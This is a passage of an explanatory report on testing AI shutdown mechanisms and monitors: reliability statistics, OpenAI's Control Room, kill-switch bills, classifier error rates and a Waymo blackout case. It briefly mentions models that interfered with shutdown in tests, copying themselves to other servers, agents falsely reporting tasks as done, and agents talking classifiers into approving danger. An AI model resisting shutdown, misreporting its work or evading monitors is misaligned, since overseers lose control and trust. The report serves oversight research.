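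Engineers can estimate the share of common faults in ordinary hardware from experience, using a method in the sixth part of the standard (IEC, 2010). They have no comparable experience of sabotage by an AI agent with administrator access, and percentages based on hardware failures such as burnt-out power supplies would not predict how often it happens.

To limit the extra false stops that a second channel brings, industrial plants often install three channels and stop when any two signal a stop. With the same figures, and if faults are independent, the probability of failure on demand would be about 0.00008, and one faulty channel could not stop the system by itself.

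False stops need a different measure, the number per year of service, because they happen while the device is waiting. If a mechanism runs for *t* years without a false stop, its owner can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/*t* a year. Showing that false stops occur less than once in ten years therefore takes 30 years of service without one. Ten copies of the mechanism could provide that in three years, but only if they fail independently, and a bad software update would affect all ten at once.

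Large AI services sometimes go down because of their own management software. After one such outage, OpenAI strengthened its tests of high-impact changes to the software that controls its machines, and started work on a circuit breaker against "large-scale unintended changes". A shutdown mechanism needs similar protection because it is designed to make a large-scale change quickly.

### How many tests are enough

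A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier's fault rates can simply try the mechanism many times. If its true reliability is R, the chance of *n* successes in a row is Rⁿ. For confidence C that the reliability is at least R, that chance must be no more than 1 − C, so the buyer needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

tests without a single failure. For 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, this gives 299 tests. For 99.9 percent reliability it gives 2,995.

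At four tests a year, 299 tests would take about 75 years. An automated ten-minute test could run 2,995 times in three weeks, so the number of tests need not be an obstacle. Making the tests resemble real emergencies is harder. Three thousand successful stops in light traffic would not show how the mechanism behaves in heavy traffic or during a network failure.

Showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 tests with no failures, or 473 tests if the buyer has decided in advance to allow one failure. Buyers should ask to see every series of tests the supplier ran, because a mechanism that is only 99 percent reliable has about a 5 percent chance of passing 299 tests by luck. If the supplier runs 20 such series, the chance that at least one will have no failures is about 64 percent.

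People also have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. OpenAI's shutdown in July missed one saved version of the model, so it would have scored well if testers counted the machines that had stopped, but failed if they checked whether everything had stopped.

### The standard for destroying a rocket

Rocket launches are an established example of a remote kill switch that must almost never fail. If a rocket veers towards a town, a safety officer can send a radio command to its flight termination system, which destroys the rocket or ends its thrust. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required US launch operators to show that this system had a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95 percent confidence level.

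In a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations checked in February 2026, the same figure applies to the command control system that sends the order. The rule covers activation switches, software, transmitters and antennas, as well as the power supply and air conditioning if reliable operation depends on them. An equally thorough list for an AI shutdown mechanism would include the login service, the chat program that sends the alarm to the staff on duty, and the phone battery of whoever must approve the order.

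Engineers prove the figure by analysis rather than by blowing up 2,995 rockets, using a method approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches. They must look for single points of failure and for sneak circuits, which are unintended paths that can set off a function or block it. The analysis therefore covers both false stops and failures on demand.

The FAA's newer launch rules require a more reliable flight abort system when a rocket failure would cause more casualties. According to the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on aborting the flight needs a "highly reliable" system if any reasonably foreseeable failure of the rocket would cause, on average, more than 0.01 casualties (one per hundred such failures) in areas the operator does not control. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a "reduced reliability" system is enough, but its design must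 still meet the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, which requires that no credible fault increase the risk to the public.

Regulators could grade AI shutdown mechanisms in the same way, setting a stricter figure for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that translates menus. They would need to estimate the harm each model could do if nobody stopped it, which is much harder than calculating where the pieces of a rocket will land.

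The rocket rules are also less precise about software. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming error is present from release and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, treats component failures and design errors as separate problems. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) asks launch operators to rank each software item by how critical it is and follow a suitable development process. IEC 61508 also has separate tables for software. A developer that quotes a single failure probability for its whole shutdown mechanism has probably either left out the software or guessed how often it fails.

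*Design for Validation* describes how aircraft inspectors take one function, such as the control of the left aileron, and follow it through the design and test records from beginning to end. The paper notes that this does not fully test the aircraft. An auditor could similarly follow a stop order for one AI agent, from the alarm to the last process the agent started. This check would be modest, but it could find gaps that a reliability calculation misses.

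### Why an AI system is harder to test

A shutdown has to reach every machine that runs the model, so checking for machines that are still running and repeating the command can matter more than the reliability of the first command. Suppose the stop command works on each machine 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 1,000 machines, the chance that all of them stop is only about 37 percent. If the mechanism checks each machine and sends a second, equally reliable command to any that are still running, the chance rises to 99.9 percent.

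The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that data centres have backup systems to save work during an outage. These systems may respond to a deliberate shutdown as if it were a breakdown and restart the model elsewhere. A realistic test has to leave the backups on and run long enough for them to react.

Customers' own copies are a further difficulty. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, stopping a model on a customer's premises requires remote access to the device, and the customer must not have tampered with it. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* said that someone would first have to find all the models on phones, laptops and company networks. A developer can report a failure probability for the copies it controls, but it should separately report how many it does not control,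 because tests in its own data centres cannot show whether those would shut down.

An agent may also have started actions that continue after it is shut down. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may still make the payment after the agent stops. The article also reports August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

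Tsipursky proposes a shutdown drill in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated jobs, including a notice waiting to go to a supplier and a queued change to a customer's account. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone else then checks whether the queued jobs stopped, whether the agent's credentials still work, whether any tasks it delegated are still running, and whether the logs recorded it all. The drill is easy to run and judge. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends also running such drills on groups of agents working together. This is sensible because about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July.

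Software updates make test results go out of date. A rocket's command system has to meet its reliability figure from the end of preflight testing, so the tests cover the equipment that will be used that day. An AI company may change its models and servers every week. If a relevant part changes after 200 clean tests, the company cannot combine those results with 99 more tests to claim 99 percent reliability. A long series of daily tests would still show how often updates break the mechanism, but it would be weaker evidence about the latest version.

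Some models have interfered with a shutdown in controlled tests. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* points out that this does not show that today's systems would resist one in real use. However, the formula assumes that a shutdown is as likely to succeed in an emergency as in a test. This is reasonable for a valve, which behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. If an AI system might not, the 299 tests no longer support the claim. The best remedy is to put the stop where it does not depend on the model's cooperation, and then to test that the model cannot reach it.

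### Stops that nobody authorised

In early 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. The dealership that sold the cars, Texas Auto Center, had fitted them with a device that could disable the starter remotely if a customer fell behind on payments. Police arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom the dealership had dismissed, and accused him of using a former colleague's password to send the commands. Several stranded owners had to call tow trucks, and some lost pay because they missed work, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010).

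The devices carried out the commands exactly, so they would have scored very well on a test of failure on demand. A separate test of who can send a command is therefore necessary.

The dealership had closed the man's own account. Schneier (2010), in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, quotes a *Wired* report that the intruder first looked up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device and began working through it alphabetically. A limit on how many cars one account could disable in a day would have stopped him early. An AI developer could likewise let one employee stop a single job but require two to stop a service with millions of users.

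Requiring a second approval makes false stops rarer but may delay a real one. If each manager is available 95 percent of the time and absences are independent, two named managers will both be available only about 90 percent of the time. If any two of five managers can approve the order, at least two will be available more than 99.99 percent of the time.

The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that people at first blamed the immobilised cars in Austin on a system failure, and that the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck’s System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010) reports that the company running the online system helped the authorities identify the suspect. A shutdown mechanism should therefore record who sent each command, so that staff can tell an intruder from a fault within minutes. Anyone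 who can use the switch should have no access to these records.

Before approval, testers could try to trigger a shutdown with former employees' passwords, forged orders and copies of old, genuine orders. The formula for counting tests is little help here because an intruder looks for a method that works rather than picking one at random. This makes 299 failed break-ins by testers weaker evidence than 299 successful stops.

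### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a mechanism called Control Room on November 9, 2026. It covers the company's research work, where the July incident began. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it operates:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
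3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

OpenAI says that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the engines don't have to check permission for every request. The company is trying to eliminate this delay. That would be worthwhile, but most of the time in an emergency will probably pass before anyone gives the instruction, since OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to investigate a severe alarm.

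The design deals with several of the problems above. The stop does not depend on the researcher's own code, which changes often, or on the agent's obedience. If the Control Room service breaks down, the engines refuse every request (it "fails closed"). According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, this applied at launch only to research on the most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which might have caught the saved version it missed in July.

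A shutdown mechanism that fails closed stops the system whenever the mechanism breaks, which reduces the risk of missed shutdowns but causes unnecessary ones. If Control Room were available 99.9 percent of the time, its breakdowns would halt research for almost nine hours a year. A research laboratory can tolerate that, but a hospital might reasonably object to being cut off every time the switch broke. OpenAI uses separate tools to take the models that serve customers out of service.

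OpenAI claims a maximum delay of 35 seconds, which is not a measure of how likely the stop is to work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results and has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were mistaken. The article adds that the research program may keep running after a stop, although it can get no more output from the model. A command that an agent had already launched might therefore finish.

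No developer, including OpenAI, appears to have published results from a full shutdown drill in 2025 or 2026. Companies may well run such drills privately. They have some reason to keep the details from attackers, but they could publish the number of drills, the number of failures and the longest delay without revealing much.

### What the proposals would require

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest companies to maintain a "technical capability" to stop their systems. The US House of Representatives' draft sets no failure rate, time limit for the stop to take effect, or schedule of tests. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to impose the duty within 90 days of enactment but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies could therefore be under the duty for three months before they see the standards.

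The draft also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable for an expired certificate found in a routine test, but the exception is not limited to tests. If the mechanism failed during a real emergency, the company could argue that it had broken no law as long as it repaired the fault within 30 days, even though disobeying an emergency order otherwise carries a fine of up to $20 million a day. And because the 30 days start only when the company discovers the defect, a company that rarely tests its mechanism can leave defects unrepaired for longer without penalty. Requiring a test every month, or after every major update, would remove that advantage.

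The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 was also vague. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The state now wants developers to demonstrate a shutdown, and the governor's announcement calls for "verified risk-containment protocols" (reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Al Bayan reports that these protocols would cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. It also reports that the independent tests would check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

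Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown might fail, including outsiders gaining access to the controls. A company would have to prove that it was complying with the rules, and if it could not, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it did. That gives developers a much stronger reason to test than the House draft does. By default, however, a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

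The value of a demonstration depends on who conducts it. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself and have the power to revoke their licences. Independent auditors would still need a standard for failing a company, and none of these accounts of the plan mentions a pass mark. If inspectors saw one successful demonstration, they could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that the mechanism works only one time in twenty.

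## How often the alarm is wrong

Even a shutdown mechanism that works perfectly will stop the wrong system if the alarm is mistaken. The error rates of monitoring software can sometimes be measured, so a buyer or regulator can ask for them as well as for the failure rate of the shutdown mechanism.

### Three measures of error

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The missed alarm rate is the share of dangerous cases that do not, so a monitor that detects 99 percent of dangerous cases has a missed alarm rate of 1 percent. Someone who has just received an alarm needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are true.

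People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. The two sides in Durham's case disagreed over a similar distinction when they discussed the stun belt's accidents.

The figures also depend on what counts as an alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines software that looks for malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. The software can allow an item, block it or refer it to a person. If referrals count as alarms, it detects 94.77 percent of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 11.70 percent. If only blocked items count, the false alarm rate falls to 1.51 percent, but detection falls to 0.80 percent. The software also referred 68.5 percent of the test traffic to a person, far more than most companies could handle. A supplier could truthfully advertise either 95 percent detection or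 1.5 percent false alarms, even though the software never achieves both together.

### A million sessions a day

Suppose that a company's agents run a million sessions a day and that ten of them are dangerous. A monitor detects 99 percent of dangerous sessions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. (These figures are invented.) On an average day it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
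|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All sessions | 1,010 | 998,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 percent of the 1,010 alarms are true. The monitor is good at telling dangerous sessions from harmless ones, but there are 100,000 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. Even if it flags only a small share of the harmless sessions, false alarms far outnumber true ones.

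The monitor's accuracy, the share of all sessions it classifies correctly, is 99.9 percent. A monitor that never raised an alarm would misclassify only ten sessions a day, for an accuracy of 99.999 percent. It would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone, despite being useless.

If *b* is the base rate (how often the dangerous event occurs among all the cases watched), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

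share of alarms that are true = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For half the alarms to be true, *f* would have to fall to about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sessions, a hundredth of its value in the example. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would make almost no difference.

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous agent behaviour very well. With 100 dangerous sessions a day instead of ten, about 9 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be true. With one a day, the share would be about 0.1 percent.

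False alarms can be a problem even when the event is common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that wrongly report a task as finished. When the detector flagged 10 percent of runs, it found 72 percent of these failures, but half of its flags were false. Those figures imply that about 7 percent of runs had these failures, 7,000 times the base rate in the example.

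If staff spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,010 alarms, the full time OpenAI allows for a severe alarm, they would need about 505 hours a day, or 63 eight-hour shifts. By the threshold worked out earlier, stopping the system automatically on every alarm would make sense only if failing to stop a real danger did at least 100 times as much harm as a false stop.

### What a second check adds

A company can reduce the number of false alarms by checking each alarm again before anyone acts on it. Suppose it runs a second check on only the 1,010 flagged sessions, which confirms 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones. If the second check's errors are independent of the monitor's, about 9.4 dangerous sessions and 10 harmless ones remain. About 48 percent of the remaining alarms are true, and staff have 19 a day to investigate.

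The second check raises the number of dangerous sessions missed in a year from about 37 to about 217. It dismisses one in 20 of the dangerous sessions that the monitor caught, and it cannot recover any that the monitor missed.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because two checks may make the same mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the monitor's false alarms come from legitimate security work that both checks mistake for an attack. The second check then confirms all 100 of those false alarms and about nine others. Only about 8 percent of the confirmed alarms are true, instead of the 48 percent expected if the checks were independent. If the second check confirmed every one of the monitor's false alarms, it would not help.

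A shared blind spot can also cause both checks to miss dangerous sessions. Suppose the company runs both checks on every session and responds if either raises an alarm. If their errors were independent, both would miss one dangerous session in 2,000, or one every 200 days. But if the second check can't detect half of the dangerous sessions that the monitor misses, both would miss about one in 190, or one every 19 days. The company would also get about 11,000 false alarms a day, because it would respond to either check's mistakes.

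### What developers and researchers have measured

Several published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) decides whether the agent may take a risky action, so the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates on the company's own data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the agent's authority unclear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later comparison of the classifier with 1,053 paid testers.

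In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a different Anthropic system on real traffic without letting it block anything. This system screens for people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Source | Setting and sample | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 0.4% | Not measured |
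| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Not applicable | 17% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Not applicable | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 31.9% of harmless actions it checked | 81.0% of all dangerous actions |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 1,053 showings of a dangerous command | Not applicable | 11% |
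| Cunningham and colleagues, weapons misuse | Real user traffic | At most about 0.05% | Unknown |

The two sets of results for auto mode differ widely, but Ji and colleagues did not consider them contradictory, because their test used much harder cases. Their result also includes actions the classifier never saw, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without a check. These edits made up 36.8 percent of the actions in the test. The classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions among the 160 it did check. Leaving unmonitored actions out of the missed alarm rate will make the whole system look safer than it is.

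Auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4 percent is per action. If the classifier checks 100 of an agent's actions and its errors are independent, it has about a 33 percent chance of wrongly blocking at least one. Anthropic limits the damage by letting the agent look for another way to do the task. The false alarms would be a much bigger problem if each one ended the session.

The classifier has two stages and shows the same trade-off as the invented example. A quick filter has a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent and misses 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. It reduces false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent, because it dismisses about one in nine of the dangerous actions the filter caught. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed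 to it.

The two stages are unlikely to be independent, because they use the same model and the same input with a different final instruction. The input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous.

A second stage can reduce false alarms without discarding real dangers, but it does not always do so. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares ways of using language models to review network intrusion alarms. In one arrangement, a review by Google's Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 13.3 a day to 3.3 without dismissing any of the attacks already found. In others, the review reduced detection from 53 percent to between 30 and 41 percent. A buyer therefore needs figures for the whole arrangement as well as for each part.

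People are not necessarily a better second check. In Anthropic's study, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused six. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding human approval to the classifier would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

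The company was testing its own product, which is reason for some caution about that result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and engineers whose own work was at risk might pay more attention. The study measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a tester who refused every command would have had a perfect score.

Cunningham and colleagues reported that their system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, or about 500 of every million exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent, or about 3,800 per million, for an earlier version. Flag rates include true alarms, but if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate cannot be much higher than the flag rate. Flag rates do not measure how many real attempts either system missed.

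*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Many of the transcripts were generated by a model. The paper uses a common score, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 when a user had spread a harmful request over several messages, and 0.99 when the harmful instruction came from outside material. An alarm can also be correct but come too late.

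The researchers then counted an alarm only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it finished the harmful task. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on the requests spread over several messages. For a shutdown, a late alarm may be no better than a missed one, because nobody can retrieve data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

### Why rare events are hard to measure

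Anthropic had only 52 real cases because someone has to catch an agent doing something dangerous in ordinary work, then record and label it. If the classifier missed nine of them, its true missed alarm rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The sample may also be too easy, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it contains no cases that everybody overlooked.

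When a monitor very rarely misses a dangerous session, reviewers have little chance of finding the misses by hand. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous session in every ten million sessions overall. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions without alarms would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one it missed.

Because real dangerous cases are scarce, testers write their own or have a model write them, but these synthetic cases may not resemble real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7 percent of the synthetic cases and 17 percent of the real ones. Part of the gap may come from the type of danger, because the synthetic cases all involved leaking data.

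The harmless test cases have to be realistic too. *Parallax* (2026) describes a monitor that wrongly blocked none of 50 legitimate agent actions in its default setting and 18 of the 50 in its strictest. A single classifier, trained to recognise malicious text, caused 14 of those 18 errors by mistaking ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email for attacks. The perfect score in the default setting is also weak evidence, since a monitor with a false alarm rate of almost 6 percent would have a 5 percent chance of passing all 50 tests.

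Larger samples reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false alarms in 10,000 tests and calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 0.038 percent. At a million sessions a day, that rate would produce about 380 false alarms daily. The calculation applies only to traffic like the test samples, which came from templates. Another monitor in the same study raised many false alarms because the testers sent about 250 samples a second, a rate it correctly treated as abnormal.

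Developers can also make a monitor look better than it is by tuning it on the same cases they use to report its performance. A developer who tries many thresholds for raising an alarm on a few dozen cases will probably find one that suits those cases by luck. Anthropic tuned auto mode's quick filter on the same 52 real cases it used to measure the filter's missed alarm rate of 6.6 percent, so that figure is probably too low.

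The usual remedy is for someone else to keep a set of test cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for a later version of auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it caught about half of the secret cases it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The gain is fairly convincing because nobody could have tuned the classifier to those cases. But the company warned that miss rates on such artificial attacks do not apply to real traffic.

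A monitor that does well on secret cases may do worse when users or their tasks change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that this remains a difficult problem for monitors that look for cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models. Many of its results were too uncertain for the researchers to recommend one design over the others.

Test sets also contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than real use does, so their precision figures mean little in practice. One of the main sets used by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. On that set, a monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones would be right in about 90 percent of its alarms. If ten sessions in a million were dangerous, only about one alarm in 10,500 would be correct.

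A supplier can correct for this by stating what share of alarms would be true at several base rates. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that detects harmful text in English and Ukrainian, does this for base rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. It uses the pessimistic end of the range for each error rate, so the calculated share stays below 100 percent even if a test produced no false alarms. A regulator could ask for the same calculation for agents with much lower base rates, because even 1 percent is a thousand times the rate in the invented example.

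### Error rates in court

American federal courts already have a rule under which judges consider error rates when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. It comes from a lawsuit that two children with serious birth defects and their parents brought against the manufacturer of Bendectin, a prescription drug for nausea. Lower courts rejected the families' eight expert witnesses because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court of the United States (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, replaced the general acceptance test with a more flexible one.

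Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, told trial judges to make sure scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. Judges should ordinarily consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how widely they accept it. For a particular technique, judges should also consider its "known or potential rate of error" and the standards that control its use.

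*Daubert* does not bind an official deciding whether to shut down an AI system. It interprets Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in court. Blackmun also linked the rule to a court's need to reach a final judgment about past events. An emergency order concerns what may happen next, and the official can withdraw it the following day. The rule might apply directly in a later lawsuit, for instance if a hospital sued over a mistaken shutdown and an expert testified that the monitor was reliable.

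Even in court, the error rate is only one consideration, and Blackmun set no maximum. But his word "potential" suggests, by analogy, that a developer with no record of real emergencies should still estimate the rate from tests. Blackmun also warned that a method may be valid for one purpose and not for another. The phases of the moon can help show whether a night was dark, he wrote, but not ordinarily whether someone was likely to behave irrationally. Similarly, a monitor that works well on conversations needs new tests before anyone relies on it to stop agents.

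Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the Daubert ruling on scientific evidence might require judges to become amateur scientists. An official in an emergency would have even less time than a judge to study statistics. That is a good reason for a regulator to examine the monitor's error rates when approving the shutdown mechanism.

### The drunk-driving mandate

The closest public debate that includes numbers is about cars. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs the US government to require technology in new passenger vehicles that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology must be passive, so drivers would not have to blow into a tube. The law does not require anyone to send a command remotely, though critics call the technology a kill switch.

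The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was supposed to issue a final rule by November 2024, though the law allows an extension of up to three years. It had not done so when it reported to Congress in February 2026. NHTSA named false positives as an unsolved problem in a January 2024 notice. According to its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the error rate around the legal alcohol limit remains "unacceptably high".

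Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA warned that even a 99.9 percent accurate system for detecting impaired drivers could make millions or tens of millions of errors annually, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. The agency knew of no technology claimed to be nearly that accurate. Its warning may understate the number of errors, because 0.1 percent of 227 billion is 227 million, and it did not explain its lower figure.

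The same report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involved an impaired driver. If the device correctly classified 99.9 percent of sober drivers and 99.9 percent of impaired ones, about 36 percent of its alarms would be true, and it would stop nearly two sober drivers for every impaired one. The share of true alarms is 1 percent in the agent example because the event to be detected is much rarer.

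An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur. A sensor can easily distinguish a sober driver from a very drunk one, but it may not reliably distinguish a driver just above the limit from one just below it. Auto mode similarly made many more mistakes when the agent's authority was unclear.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which supports the mandate, argues in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that passive technology already exists. The Reason Foundation replies in *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* that passive sensors cannot yet reliably tell impaired drivers from others. On the present evidence, the critics are right about accuracy. Several states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but NHTSA found no production system that could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. Congress has nevertheless kept the mandate.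 In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026).

Supporters still have a good argument, because false alarms matter less when the danger is great. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the limit, and NHTSA estimates that deaths in alcohol-related crashes cost society about $165 billion. If every car had a device that was 99.9 percent accurate and prevented nearly all of those deaths, the benefit would exceed the harm as long as the 227 million false stops cost less than about $700 each on average. Most people would probably lose less than that by missing a trip, but someone driving to a hospital could lose much more. The agency has not decided what accuracy would be enough.

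## What harm a shutdown does and when a smaller step is enough

The harm from shutting down an AI system depends on what the system was doing and how well people can manage without it, just as stopping a car by mistake can inconvenience one driver and endanger another. Whoever orders a shutdown therefore needs evidence about what the shutdown would do, as well as about the danger of leaving the system running.

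### When "off" is a safe state

Turning off a chatbot that helps people write letters does little harm, because its users can write the letters themselves or try another chatbot. Staff can therefore reasonably stop it on fairly weak evidence.

A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations is in a harder position. Suppose, for illustration, that its doctors write 200 prescriptions an hour and its pharmacists can check only 80 an hour without the model. Four hours after a shutdown, 480 prescriptions are waiting. If the surrounding software treats a missing response from the model as approval, dangerous prescriptions get through, and if it holds every prescription back, urgent medicines arrive late. The safe state is probably an older model or a manual procedure with extra staff, and somebody has to arrange either one beforehand.

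Shutting down a driverless car while it is moving is dangerous because nobody is steering. Braking to a halt is better, unless the car would stop on a railway crossing or outside a fire station. The car is safe once it is parked out of the way, and it needs its driving software to get there. A remote stop should therefore normally be an instruction to park. If the driving software is itself the danger, operators may have to accept a worse place to stop.

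### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Nobody sent these cars a shutdown command. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number and answers slowed. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, for example, 150 are waiting after half an hour, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue.

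Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

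Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The suspension did not clear the streets at once. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

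One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew heading to a fire, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledged that it could not easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

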